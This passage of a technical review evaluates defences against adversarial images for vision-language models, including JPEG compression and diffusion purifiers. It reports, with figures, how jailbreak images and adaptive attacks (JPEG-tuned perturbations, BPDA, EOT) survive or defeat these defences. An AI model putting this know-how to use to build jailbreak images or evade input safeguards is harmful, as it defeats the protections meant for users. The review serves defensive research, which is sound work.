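In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) attacked ImageBind and AudioCLIP, encoders that place images, sounds and text in one shared space, so that a photo of a dog and the word "dog" get similar embeddings. They altered 100 ImageNet photos by up to 16/255 so that each photo's embedding moved close to that of a randomly chosen label. A classifier that picks the nearest label then chose the attacker's label every time. After JPEG compression, it chose the attacker's label for 5% of the images with ImageBind and 27% with AudioCLIP.

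Comparing an image's embeddings before and after compression can also expose an attack. Zhang and colleagues found that the ImageBind embeddings of ordinary photos and their JPEG copies had a similarity of 0.88, where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.23 for attacked photos. A developer could therefore use JPEG to detect attacks without changing the image itself, at least until attackers learn to keep the two embeddings close.

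How much compression is needed varies a lot between attacks. *DRIFT* (2026) applied an adversarial patch to models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. At quality 75 and above, the patch still worked in 75% to 100% of attempts on two of the four sets of simulated tasks. On three of the sets, its success rate fell to between 0% and 12% only at a quality of about 50 to 60 and below. A patch may change its pixels by any amount, so it can change each coefficient far more than PRAC can, which would explain why larger rounding steps are needed to remove the change.

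Some attacks survive moderate compression without being tuned for it. *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes a single perturbation that works on many images. At JPEG quality 90 it spoiled captions in 88.9% of cases, against 68.6% for a competing method. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) presents an attack that doesn't need the target model's weights. On open models it succeeded in 88.6% of attempts without a defence and 70.1% with JPEG. The paper attributes this robustness to large-scale structure in the perturbation, which fits the arithmetic above because JPEG rounds the coefficients for such structure in small steps. Attacks built to transfer between models may acquire this structure as a by-product, because they can't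 rely on fine patterns that only one encoder responds to.

### Jailbreak images at qualities 95 and 90

Those tests all concern misread images or misdirected robots. In *Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested JPEG on jailbreak images with a budget of 32/255. They compared two attacks, each of which uses a single image for all prompts. The toxic-continuation attack, which Qi and colleagues used for their panda picture, tunes the image so that the model continues a sentence that is already toxic. The benign-to-toxic attack tunes it so that the model produces toxic words after a harmless beginning such as "Humans need", and mixes in some of the toxic-continuation objective.

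The table gives the percentage of answers that Llama Guard 3, a model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, marked unsafe. Most requests in the three prompt sets are plainly harmful.

| Model and prompt set | Clean image | Toxic continuation: no JPEG | Quality 95 | Quality 90 | Benign-to-toxic: no JPEG | Quality 95 | Quality 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, AdvBench | 16.9 | 25.5 | 16.7 | 15.9 | 58.6 | 39.7 | 34.8 |
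| LLaVA-1.5, HarmBench | 39.2 | 48.0 | 43.3 | 40.8 | 75.5 | 52.0 | 49.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, StrongREJECT | 22.2 | 30.1 | 22.3 | 22.4 | 73.6 | 39.8 | 40.9 |
| InstructBLIP, AdvBench | 62.1 | 77.9 | 75.3 | 60.8 | 83.6 | 82.9 | 65.6 |
| InstructBLIP, HarmBench | 56.3 | 73.7 | 70.3 | 66.7 | 84.8 | 81.5 | 71.2 |
| InstructBLIP, StrongREJECT | 75.2 | 83.0 | 82.9 | 82.8 | 87.2 | 85.1 | 83.3 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that JPEG reduces toxic-continuation attacks to near the clean level and that benign-to-toxic attacks stay robust. For LLaVA-1.5, the first conclusion holds, but the second depends on the comparison. The benign-to-toxic image still produced many unsafe answers at quality 90, but on these three prompt sets compression removed 57% to 72% of the increase over baseline caused by the perturbation, a large effect for such mild compression.

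The first half doesn't hold for InstructBLIP. On StrongREJECT, the continuation attack scored 82.8% at quality 90 and 83.0% without compression, so JPEG made almost no difference. On HarmBench, the attack kept more than half of its effect. InstructBLIP gives unsafe answers to most of these prompts even with a clean image, which leaves little room for an attack to raise the rate or a purifier to lower it.

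Mild compression can make an attack more effective. Detoxify, a toxicity classifier that Kim and colleagues also used, flagged 7.8% of InstructBLIP's AdvBench answers under the continuation attack without compression, 17.9% at quality 95, and 1.7% at quality 90. Rounding can enlarge a perturbation at high quality settings, as the first table shows, but nobody has shown that this caused the increase at quality 95.

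Llama Guard's results also suggest that something other than rounding weakens the perturbation. At quality 95, most rounding steps are small compared with a perturbation of up to 32/255, yet compression brought the continuation attack on LLaVA-1.5 almost back to the baseline on two of the three sets. A likely cause is the halved colour resolution, which averages away any colour pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next, whatever the quality setting.

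These results could understate or overstate how well JPEG works. Kim and colleagues tested nothing stronger than quality 90, where the quantization steps are about 40% of those at quality 75, and stronger compression might have removed more. They also used only grey-box attacks, whereas a user making a jailbreak image can compress it, check whether it still works, and adjust it.

### Why rounding misleads the person testing it

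JPEG's rounding step blocks attacks that rely on gradients, which can mislead a defender into thinking that JPEG is secure. With a step of 40, every coefficient between −20 and 20 becomes 0, so a tiny change to the input usually leaves the output unchanged. The derivative of rounding is zero everywhere except at the jumps between output values, where it is undefined. PGD uses the gradient to decide how to change the image, and the chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all stages together, so the zero from rounding makes the whole gradient zero. PGD run directly through real JPEG therefore makes no progress, and robust accuracy looks excellent even though adversarial images may still exist.

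Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) uses its smooth substitute for rounding only to compute the gradient. The evaluator still passes the image through real JPEG, rounding included, to compute the model's answer. Rounding rises in steps with an average slope of one, so the substitute's slope usually points the attack in a useful direction, even though it is wrong at nearly every point. A poor direction weakens the attack, so a failed BPDA attack does not prove robustness. A successful attack does show that the defence fails on that image, because the evaluator tests the final image on the real defence.

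*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* introduced the method and applied it to input transformations including JPEG and bit-depth reduction. It reduced an ImageNet classifier's accuracy to 0% when the strongest of these transformations was used as a defence. The multimodal tests use a close variant that replaces JPEG with a smooth approximation throughout the optimisation.

### Attackers who plan for JPEG

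| Target | No JPEG | JPEG, attack unaware of it | JPEG, attack tuned to it | Unattacked image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind, 16/255 | 100% | 5% | 88% | 0% |
| AudioCLIP, 16/255 | 100% | 27% | 94% | 1% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8/255 | 93.3% | 21.6% | 53.3% | 19.5% |
| EvoCUA, 8/255 | 75.4% | 27.5% | 45.1% | 21.6% |
| Kimi-VL, 8/255 | 97.7% | 19.2% | 34.4% | 20.2% |
| GLM-4.6V, 8/255 | 82.5% | 22.2% | 32.4% | 21.9% |

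The first two rows show the illusions of Zhang and colleagues, and the other four show PRAC at quality 75. JPEG gives the encoders almost no protection once the attacker models it, but it still gives the shopping agents some. Seip and Hein write that tuning recovers a large part of the lost success. That is fair for Qwen3-VL and EvoCUA, where the attack regained a little under half of its advantage over an unattacked photo, but for Kimi-VL and GLM-4.6V it regained less than a fifth.

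The difference probably has to do with how much the attacker controls. Zhang and colleagues could change the whole image with twice the perturbation budget, and they only had to move one embedding towards a target. In the shopping test, the photo filled 6.7% of the screen, and the attack had to work in any of five positions, next to products the attacker couldn't choose. An attacker under that many constraints can't easily also make the perturbation survive JPEG.

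JPEG compression seems to weaken even successful attacks. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on ImageBind, altered images reached a similarity of 0.77 with the attacker's label without JPEG, while JPEG-tuned images reached only 0.40 after compression. A photo and its correct label have a similarity of about 0.29, so 0.40 is still enough to make the attacker's label the nearest one. Harder tasks may need a higher similarity. In another of their experiments, without compression, altered images that reached a similarity of 0.37 steered an image generator to the attacker's target in only 38% of cases. The 88% success rate at choosing a label may therefore overstate what a JPEG-tuned image could do to a system that generates its output freely.

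Tuning against *DRIFT*'s robots gave a weaker result, raising the patch's success from 2% to 28.7% at quality 50. This report has no comparable published figure for jailbreak images. Kim and colleagues allow a budget of 32/255, four times PRAC's, and a user who jailbreaks a model controls the whole image, so that user's situation is closer to Zhang and colleagues' than to the seller's.

A defender can respond by varying the JPEG quality, as *SHIELD* did. *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022) found that photos altered to defeat face recognition worked less well at JPEG qualities other than the one they were tuned for. On ImageBind, too, JPEG-tuned images worked better with compression (88%) than without it (72%), though on AudioCLIP the reverse was true. An attacker can use EOT against random quality, but is then limited to patterns that survive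 every setting. EOT also works against added noise. Seip and Hein observe that noise, unlike JPEG, is random and can't simply go into the optimisation, but this protects less than it may seem to.

### Can compression make an attack easier?

Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) claim in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* that compression can strengthen attacks on image classifiers. They argue that compression removes information the classifier relies on, which moves the image closer to the boundary where its label changes. In their main experiments, they compress the image first, and the attacker then alters the compressed version. On ImageNet, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, was 9.67% under ordinary PGD and 0.98% under PGD after compression.

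The paper states that the budgets were identical, but its listed settings give ordinary PGD 2/255 and five steps, and the compressed version about 5/255 and ten steps. When it varies both budgets together, on the small images of CIFAR-100, the gap is modest. With a one-step attack at a budget of 0.02 of the pixel range, accuracy was 42.1% without compression and 38.2% with it. The paper says the gap grows with the budget, but in its own figures the gap shrinks to 0.7 points at 0.08. On the same dataset, ordinary PGD did more damage than the compressed version to both listed ResNets. ResNet-18's accuracy was 0.01% under ordinary PGD and 4.73% under the compressed version. The paper also gives 10.03% as the accuracy of one model under the same attack at two different budgets, so its exact numbers deserve some caution.

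Their theoretical argument is also flawed. It limits how fast the classifier's scores can change as the image changes, and derives from this a maximum distance to the decision boundary. But such a limit gives a minimum distance, because the image must change by at least that much before the scores can reach the boundary. A smaller guaranteed minimum doesn't mean that the boundary has moved closer.

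Some evidence still supports the claim. For six adversarially trained classifiers, compressing the image first lowered accuracy under PGD, with a budget of 8/255, by a further 4.5 to 8.2 points. Compression alone may account for part of that drop. On ImageNet, JPEG without any attack lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.1% to 66.3%, although at a lower quality setting than in the combined attacks.

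A purifier instead compresses the image after the attacker has altered it. Evans and colleagues tested this order too, and the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-100 under a one-step attack rose from 23.4% to 45.9%. They also sampled points around correctly classified images, compressed each point, and found that the share classified correctly fell as JPEG quality dropped from 95 to 10. Heavy compression thus leaves the classifier less room for error, which an adaptive attacker might exploit.

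In the adaptive tests on multimodal models, this disadvantage never outweighed the benefit. Every JPEG-tuned attack in the table above did worse than the original attack did against the undefended model. The amplifier setting requires an attacker who can alter an image after a platform compresses it and before the model receives it. If compression is the last step before the model, everything the attacker adds has to pass through that compression.

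## How have diffusion purifiers been adapted to vision-language models?

DiffPure, with its fixed noise level and ready-made diffusion model, can purify images for a VLM just as it does for a classifier. Purifiers built for VLMs each change a different part of this design. DiffCAP chooses the noise level for each image, CLIPure cleans the embedding instead of the pixels, CoDefend trains its denoiser on attacked images, and F3 uses no denoiser. Another adaptation, DiffPure-VLM, targets jailbreak images. Unless noted otherwise, the tests below use grey-box attacks meant to make the VLM misread an image.

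### Adding noise until the embedding settles

Fu and colleagues designed DiffCAP to find the least noise that each image needs. It uses an image encoder as a gauge, by default a small version of CLIP, a pair of encoders that learned from captioned pictures to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. The purifier works in a loop:

1. Embed the incoming image.
2. Raise the noise level by 0.01 (10 of 1,000 diffusion steps) and embed the noisier image.
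3. Compute the cosine similarity between the last two embeddings (1 means the same direction).
4. If the similarity is below 0.96, go back to step 2. Otherwise, stop adding noise.
5. Run a pretrained diffusion model in reverse from that level to recover a clean picture.

The threshold of 0.96 comes from a calibration run on 100 pairs of clean and attacked images. The developer adds noise to both images, again in steps of 0.01, and records the similarity between successive embeddings. At first, the clean and attacked images give different sets of scores. The developer stops once the two sets are statistically indistinguishable and uses the average score of the clean images as the threshold. With 100 to 300 pairs and three random seeds, the threshold was 0.958 ± 0.003, and five different CLIP encoders gave values from 0.956 to 0.967. The threshold is therefore stable, although a developer needs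 some attacked images to compute it.

A settled embedding doesn't show that the attack is gone. Fu and colleagues prove that the expected change between successive embeddings shrinks as noise accumulates, but the proof applies equally to clean and attacked images. Each step adds less noise relative to what is already there, and near level 1 the embedding would be steady because the image is almost entirely noise. The rule can also stop adding noise too early. For budgets above 4/255, Fu and colleagues impose a minimum noise level of 0.04. A deployed purifier can't know the attacker's budget, so its developer would have to apply that minimum to every image or accept weaker protection against larger perturbations.

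### What the recovery theorem assumes

DiffCAP's recovery theorem for classifiers assumes that the correct label has a fixed lead at every noise level, and that multiplying every pixel value by the same positive number leaves the label unchanged. The second assumption matters little in practice, because the low noise levels that DiffCAP uses shrink pixel values by only a percent or two.

The theorem's condition on the size of the perturbation is more restrictive:

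$$M=\ln\!\left(1+\Big(\frac{2\,\|\delta\|_2}{\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)}\Big)^{2}\right)\;\le\;\beta_{\min}.$$

Here $p_1$ is the lowest probability of the correct label under noise, $p_2$ is the highest probability of any other label, and $\beta_{\min}$ is the starting value of the noise schedule, which is 0.1 in the experiments. If $p_1$ is 90% and $p_2$ is 10%, the condition allows a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 0.2, for pixel values from 0 to 1. The smallest perturbation in the experiments, 2/255 per pixel value, can have an ℓ2 norm of 3.0 on a 224-by-224 image.

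The proof would also work under the weaker condition that $M$ stays below the integral of $\beta$ over the whole schedule, which is 10.05. The 2/255 perturbation easily meets this condition, but the theorem then guarantees recovery only from a noise level of about 0.56 upwards, where the picture keeps a fifth of its contrast. DiffCAP usually stops well below 0.075, the level that Fu and colleagues use for DiffPure. The theorem therefore doesn't explain DiffCAP's success at such low levels, which is an experimental finding.

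### Results on captions, questions and labels

Fu and colleagues attacked two VLMs, OpenFlamingo-9B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, on captioning and question answering with 500 random images. They also attacked CLIP alone on classification with 1,000 images. For captioning and question answering, they ran 100 steps of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, then repeated the attack at higher numerical precision on the images where the models still scored well.

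They compared the purifiers with two adversarially trained encoders. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo both use CLIP's image encoder, so a developer can replace it with a copy fine-tuned on attacked images. TeCoA fine-tunes the encoder with ImageNet's labels, while FARE uses no labels and computes its loss from the embeddings of attacked images. The table shows the versions of both that were trained on perturbations of 4/255 and tested at the same budget. The caption columns give CIDEr scores, and the others give accuracy in percent.

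| Defence | LLaVA: COCO captions | LLaVA: Flickr30k captions | LLaVA: VQAv2 questions | LLaVA: TextVQA questions | CLIP: Caltech101 labels | CLIP: ImageNet-R labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 35.3 | 19.5 | 31.7 | 9.3 | 60.9 | 41.9 |
| FARE | 40.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 10.9 | 64.1 | 40.6 |
| JPEG-DL | 77.2 | 47.9 | 45.8 | 21.1 | 33.4 | 16.4 |
| DiffPure | 105.0 | 63.2 | 66.0 | 22.2 | 83.1 | 79.7 |
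| CLIPure | 3.4 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 80.1 | 84.6 |
| DiffCAP | 116.9 | 72.1 | 68.5 | 28.9 | 80.9 | 81.1 |
| No attack, no defence | 115.5 | 77.5 | 74.5 | 37.1 | 83.3 | 87.9 |

Both diffusion purifiers undo most of the damage. DiffCAP scores 1.4 points higher on COCO captions than the undefended model does on unattacked photos, but with so few images that difference means little.

DiffCAP outperforms DiffPure because it damages the picture less, not because it removes more of the attack. With DiffPure, LLaVA's caption score was 106.5 on unattacked COCO photos and 105.0 on attacked ones. With DiffCAP, it was 120.4 and 116.9. The attack lowered the score by only a few points with either purifier, and DiffCAP already scored higher on unattacked photos. The difference in damage matters most on TextVQA, where the model has to read text in the image.

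JPEG-DL, the compression layer with trained quantization steps, works almost as well as the diffusion purifiers against small perturbations but much less well against larger ones, which cross more of JPEG's rounding boundaries. With JPEG-DL, LLaVA scored 106.4 on COCO captions at 2/255, 77.2 at 4/255 and 5.0 at 16/255, compared with 1.5 for the undefended model. At 16/255, LLaVA scored 100.0 with DiffPure and 109.7 with DiffCAP, which had its minimum noise level of 0.04 applied.

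The comparison with FARE and TeCoA probably favours the purifiers. A retrained encoder is part of the model, so an attacker with the model's gradients can attack it directly, but none of the attacks in these tests targeted the purifiers. The low scores of FARE and TeCoA at least reflect attacks optimised against the system in use.

The ranking of defenses on image classification doesn't carry over to captioning. FARE beat JPEG-DL by 31 points on Caltech101 but lost to it by 36 points on COCO captions. DiffPure slightly beat DiffCAP on Caltech101 but trailed it on every captioning and question-answering dataset. A developer who relies on classification results could easily choose the wrong purifier for a VLM.

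Fu and colleagues also tried a targeted attack, which makes MiniGPT-4 describe a scene of the attacker's choosing. They scored how closely the model's answer matched the attacker's text, and unattacked images scored 0.42. The attack raised the score to 0.73, and DiffCAP lowered it to 0.47. When the attacker could also refine the image by querying the model, the score was 0.76 without DiffCAP and 0.44 with it.

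Lin and colleagues independently reproduced part of these results. They wrote their own version of DiffCAP and measured accuracy on attacked images at 4/255, with 1,000 images per dataset. They got 80.5% on Caltech101 and 80.4% on ImageNet-R, compared with the published 80.9% and 81.1%. They didn't repeat the tests on attacked captions.

### Cleaning the embedding

*CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) purifies the image embedding after the encoder produces it. It is designed to protect CLIP as a classifier that matches images to prompts such as "a photo of a dog". The attacker needs to move one image embedding away from the right prompt, and the purifier is meant to move it back without knowing which prompt is right.

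To do so, it needs a measure of how normal an embedding looks. One variant, CLIPure-Diff, takes this from a component of the image generator DALL-E 2 that models CLIP embeddings by diffusion. The other, CLIPure-Cos, uses the similarity between the image's embedding $z$ and the embedding $\bar t$ of a prompt with the class name left out, "a photo of a." It then moves the embedding in small steps towards higher similarity:

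$$u\;\leftarrow\;u+\eta\,\frac{\partial \cos(z,\bar t\,)}{\partial u},\qquad z=r\,u .$$

Here $u$ is the direction of the embedding, $r$ its length and $\eta$ the step size. The update changes only the direction, because CLIP compares embeddings by angle. When the developers updated the whole vector instead, they struggled to get robust accuracy above 10% on ImageNet.

With the direction-only update, CLIPure raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 from 0% undefended to 65.0% with CLIPure-Diff and 72.6% with CLIPure-Cos. In the same comparison, DiffPure reached 44.4%, TeCoA 44.3% and FARE 33.3%. CLIPure describes its attacks as adaptive, so these figures come from a harder test than the grey-box results in the table above.

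In the same table, CLIPure barely improves captions. LLaVA scored 3.4 on attacked COCO photos with CLIPure and 3.1 without it. Fu and colleagues attribute this to CLIPure cleaning only one of the embeddings that CLIP's encoder produces, the one that summarises the whole picture. Classification uses only this embedding, but LLaVA writes its captions from the patch embeddings, which reach the language model with the attacker's changes intact.

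Applying the same update to the patch embeddings would not be a simple fix. CLIP is trained to match only the image's summary embedding with text, so a patch's similarity to a blank prompt is weak evidence that the patch looks normal. A purifier for LLaVA's 576 patch embeddings would need another measure, such as one from a diffusion model trained on them.

### Training the denoiser on attacks

Zhu, Hua and colleagues (2025) object in *CODEFEND* that DiffPure's denoiser was never trained to remove perturbations. They collected pairs of attacked and original images and used them to fine-tune InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits an image according to a written instruction. The instruction was "Remove the adversarial noise while preserving original image details". InstructPix2Pix runs diffusion on a version of the image compressed by an autoencoder, and the fine-tuning adjusts only the denoising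 network.

CoDefend's network learns to predict the noise added to the original image, using the attacked image as an input. The attack therefore reaches the network without any added noise, whereas DiffPure partly covers the attack with noise before denoising. CoDefend's protection depends on the network having learnt which patterns to leave out.

The second part of the defence changes the text. For each training question, Zhu and colleagues searched for a short prefix to the question that made the open VLMs BLIP and BLIP-2 answer correctly about the purified image. They then fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2 7B to write such a prefix for any new question. Neither part of the defence needs access to the protected model's weights.

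On attacks of the kinds it had trained on, CoDefend beat DiffPure on most measures. Under one of these attacks, taken from research on fooling Google's Bard chatbot, BLIP-2 answered 31.3% of questions correctly without a defence, 46.9% with DiffPure, 62.5% with CoDefend's purifier alone and 65.6% with the prefix as well. These percentages are all multiples of 1/32, so the test set probably had 32 questions, with the prefix adding one correct answer. The other test sets of this kind seem to have between 18 and 32 questions.

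The tests on unseen attacks are larger and more informative. In these tests, the purifier was trained only on the Bard attack and then tested on three others. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Model and unseen attack | No defence | DiffPure | CoDefend's purifier | Purifier and prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, VLAttack | 50.4 | 44.5 | 58.8 | 50.4 |
| BLIP, BSA | 61.8 | 50.4 | 64.1 | 56.5 |
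| BLIP, transfer attack | 53.5 | 74.8 | 89.0 | 82.7 |
| BLIP-2, transfer attack | 37.1 | 36.4 | 39.1 | 41.1 |
| MiniGPT-4, transfer attack | 66.9 | 76.8 | 74.8 | 74.8 |

The purifier generalised to new attacks better than might be expected of a network trained on only one. The prefix generalised poorly, lowering BLIP's accuracy under all three attacks and, under BSA, leaving it below that of the undefended model. DiffPure also did worse than no defence in three of the five cases, presumably because it blurred details needed to answer the questions.

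Zhu and colleagues also report that CoDefend cut the success rate of every targeted captioning attack to 0%. DiffPure did the same, so this measure can't show which defense works better.

CoDefend's lead over DiffPure may partly reflect DiffPure's settings. The comparison used DiffPure's standard ImageNet configuration, for which its developers chose a noise level of 0.15. Fu and colleagues used half that level when purifying images for LLaVA. A fairer comparison would have tuned DiffPure's noise level for captioning and question answering, as Zhu and colleagues tuned their own denoiser.

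### Adding noise without removing it

*Fighting Fire with Fire (F3)* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) purifies images without a denoiser. It examines the model's attention, meaning the weights the model gives each image embedding when producing the first word of its answer. Attacks changed these weights markedly. Adding random noise to an attacked image did not restore correct answers, but it moved the weights part of the way back to their values for the clean image. F3 uses this shift as a guide.

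The method makes a noisy copy of the incoming image $x'$, with random noise $r$ of up to 16/255, and compares the attention $A$ for the two versions. It then computes how each pixel value affects the difference and shifts the pixels to reduce it:

$$g=\nabla_{x'}\big\|A(x')-A(x'+r)\big\|_2,\qquad x_{\text{pure}}=x'-\beta\,w\,\mathrm{sign}(g).$$

The limit $\beta$ is 32/255 in the main setting, and $w$ is a weight between 0 and 1 for each pixel value, derived from the gradient. The resulting image looks noisier than the attacked one. Because F3 needs gradients through the VLM, only developers who have the model's weights can use it.

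On 1,000 questions about photographs, an attack with no fixed budget cut InstructBLIP's score from 76.0 to 24.9, and F3 raised it to 54.7. Plain random noise of up to 32/255 raised it only to 31.3, so the direction of the shift matters. Under a 16/255 attack, F3 raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score from 17.2 to 54.9, compared with 76.2 on clean images. On the newer Qwen2.5-VL 3B, it raised the score from 22.7 to 47.6, compared with 80.5 on clean images.

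Two results cast doubt on the attention-based explanation, because the quality of the attention target seems to matter very little. An earlier version of F3, which chose the size of each shift at random up to the limit $\beta$, scored 45.9 when its target was the clean image's true attention, which a real defender never has. It scored 46.2 when the target came from the noisy copy instead, and even a copy with noise of only 2/255 gave 44.6.

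The later version replaced the random size with the weight $w$. Its developers credit the improvement to finer control, but it may come mainly from larger shifts, since a random size between 0 and $\beta$ averages half of $\beta$. With a limit of 16/255, the later version scored 45.4, almost the same as the earlier version at 32/255. At 8/255 it scored 36.0, close to the earlier version's 37.2 at 16/255.

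F3 had mixed results against DiffPure. On InstructBLIP, DiffPure scored 61.6 under attack and F3 scored 52.5. On questions built from ImageNet photographs, F3 scored 65.1% and DiffPure 59.9%. F3 is attractive mostly because it runs faster.

### Fixed or per-image noise

The designs differ most directly in whether the purifier estimates how much noise each image needs. The evidence for DiffCAP's per-image rule comes mainly from its lead over DiffPure at a fixed noise level of 0.075. When Fu and colleagues also ran DiffPure at 0.020, DiffCAP's lead on LLaVA's captions fell from 11.2 points to 5.2 at an attack budget of 2/255, and from 11.9 to 5.9 at 4/255. About half of the original lead thus came from using less noise on every image. A fixed level between 0.020 and 0.075 might close more of the gap. However, DiffPure did worse at 0.020 than at 0.075 against an 8/255 attack that took the purifier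 into account.

Lin and colleagues compared three purifiers that adapt the noise to the input, including DiffCAP and SSNI, with diffusion purification at fixed noise levels. They used screenshots of shopping pages where the attacker had altered one product photo by up to 64/255. Under attack, the agent's accuracy was 56.7% with SSNI, which estimates a noise level for each part of the page, and 75.0% with a fixed level of 0.175. Accuracy on clean pages was the same for both. SSNI's estimate for the altered photo rose by less than 0.001 above its clean value of 0.078. The perturbation consisted of broad, smooth changes that look like ordinary picture content.

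With DiffCAP, accuracy on these pages was 28.3%, and four variants of its stopping rule did little better, reaching at most 35.0%. A fixed noise level of 0.048 did equally well on clean pages and gave 33.3% under attack. The other purifier, Divide-and-Conquer, adds more noise where the model's attention is higher. Without this targeting, accuracy under attack fell from 87.5% to 84.2%, a difference that could be due to chance with 60 pages.

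The attacker in these tests fooled the estimate without knowing about any purifier. The perturbations were at least four times larger than those in DiffCAP's own tests, so per-image noise may still be useful against faint attacks.

### Pixels or embeddings

CLIPure argues for purifying CLIP embeddings instead of pixels because attacks are easier to detect in embeddings. Using 512 ImageNet images, it compared the likelihoods that a generative model assigns to clean and attacked inputs. The likelihoods were nearly the same for pixels, even with a strong diffusion model, but the gap was several orders of magnitude larger for CLIP embeddings. CLIPure also derives a lower bound on purification error that falls as clean and attacked inputs become easier to distinguish, though a low bound doesn't guarantee a small error.

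Pixel purifiers have a practical advantage over embedding purifiers. The cleaned image passes through the whole encoder, so every embedding the language model receives comes from cleaned input, whichever ones the VLM uses. An embedding purifier has to target the right embeddings and model each kind well, which is harder for models like Qwen3-VL that feed image features into several layers of the language model.

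### Off-the-shelf or trained denoisers

CoDefend tested whether training was necessary by comparing its denoiser, a fine-tuned InstructPix2Pix, with the unmodified model. The similarity between the features of purified and original images was 0.50 before fine-tuning and 0.84 after. This shows that a general image editor is a poor purifier without fine-tuning. The result applies less to the diffusion models in DiffPure and DiffCAP, which learned to remove noise from photographs and restored most of LLaVA's performance without training on attacks.

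F3 raises a different objection to off-the-shelf denoisers, that a diffusion model trained on one kind of picture distorts others, such as charts and documents. DiffCAP offers some evidence that this problem doesn't affect every kind of unfamiliar image. Fu and colleagues used it on handwritten digits, which look nothing like photographs, and CLIP labelled 79.6% of the attacked digits correctly, compared with 75.2% of clean digits without a purifier. On black-and-white sketches, CLIP labelled 52.5% correctly under attack, compared with 58.5% of clean sketches. But recognising a digit or the outline of an animal requires much less detail than reading a chart, and a denoiser that invents plausible but wrong numbers in charts could still pass both tests.

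## Does purification stop jailbreak images?

A diffusion purifier removes most of the effect a jailbreak image adds if the attacker didn't plan for the purifier. It can't make a model refuse a request that the model would have answered if shown an ordinary picture. On MiniGPT-4, the most tested model, 30% to 54% of the attack's effect remained after light purification in one set of experiments. None of the attackers in the tests below planned for the purifier, and some also lacked the target model's weights.

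### DiffPure against the panda image

The panda image that Qi and colleagues optimised on hateful sentences also makes MiniGPT-4 answer unrelated harmful requests. When given an image with no limit on the perturbation, the model fulfilled 78.5% of requests for hateful content about particular groups, up from 26.2%, and 91.1% of requests for disinformation, up from 48.9%.

The DiffPure test used 1,225 toxicity-prone prompts from RealToxicityPrompts instead of requests. Google's Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, gave each answer six scores, including profanity and threat, and the attack counted as successful if any score was above 0.5. The denoiser was Stable Diffusion v1.5, a general-purpose image generator, with noise of standard deviation 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75.

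Wang and colleagues later purified the same attack images with a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, using 50, 100 or 150 of 1,000 steps. These correspond to noise levels of about 0.17, 0.32 and 0.46 on the linear schedule above. The table gives MiniGPT-4's attack success rate in percent, and the clean-image baseline is 34.8%.

| Attack budget | No purifier | Stable Diffusion, 0.25 | Stable Diffusion, 0.5 | Stable Diffusion, 0.75 | ImageNet model, 50 steps | ImageNet model, 100 steps | ImageNet model, 150 steps |
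|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 53.6 | 49.8 | 37.5 | 48.1 | 45.0 | 37.6 | 37.7 |
| 32/255 | 59.4 | 48.8 | 32.7 | 36.1 | 45.5 | 43.8 | 42.3 |
| 64/255 | 67.2 | 29.9 | 37.1 | 39.3 | 44.5 | 42.1 | 44.1 |
| No limit | 66.0 | 33.8 | 32.8 | 31.0 | – | – | – |

Purification was effective at all three noise strengths against Qi and colleagues' images with unlimited perturbations, which matters because jailbreak images need not be subtle. Against the smallest perturbation, two of the three strengths left 70% to 80% of the attack's effect in place, so Qi and colleagues are wrong to conclude that all three are effective there.

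The smallest perturbation was the hardest to remove, which is odd because a given amount of noise hides a small change better than a large one. The most likely explanation is that each perturbation budget was tested with only one attacked image. The published margins of error, a point or two, come from repeating the whole evaluation three times, so they don't measure how much the result would vary between attacked images.

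The two purifiers also gave different results on the same image. At a perturbation size of 64/255, Stable Diffusion at its weakest setting brought the rate below the baseline, while the ImageNet model never got it under 42%. Stable Diffusion works on an image compressed by an autoencoder, and the compression may discard part of the perturbation before any noise is added. Neither study measured the effect of compression separately.

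### Random noise makes models less safe

In Wang and colleagues' 50-step results, the success rate stays close to 45% whatever the attack budget. Their explanation starts from a separate finding that plain Gaussian noise makes VLMs more toxic. Although this noise is not optimised and carries no message, adding it with a standard deviation of about a tenth of the pixel range raised the success rate from 34.8% to 44.1% on MiniGPT-4, from 50.5% to 57.2% on InternVL2 and from 57.7% to 60.1% on LLaVA-1.5.

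The effect levels off as the noise increases. On MiniGPT-4 the rate was 38.5% with noise of 15/255, 44.1% with 30/255, 46.3% with 50/255 and 44.1% with 75/255. The effect also appears in newer models. In a supplement, Wang and colleagues report that noise of 70/255 raised the rate from 36.8% to 46.1% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 43.9% to 54.0% on InternVL2.5-8B. Llama 3.2 Vision changed least of the four models they tried, from 45.4% to 48.5%.

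They say this happens because developers rarely train these models on noisy images, so noise disrupts the models' safety behaviour along with everything else. Helpfulness fell too, with InternVL2 dropping from 59.9 to 54.4 on MM-Vet, a set of open-ended questions about images. GPT-4 marks each answer from 0 (wrong) to 1 (right), and the score is the average as a percentage.

This complicates the use of plain noise, the defence that takes the least compute. Noise returned a shopping agent to its baseline when a seller had tampered with a product photo, but when the concern is harmful text, leaving the noise in the image has its own drawback.

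### What DiffPure leaves behind

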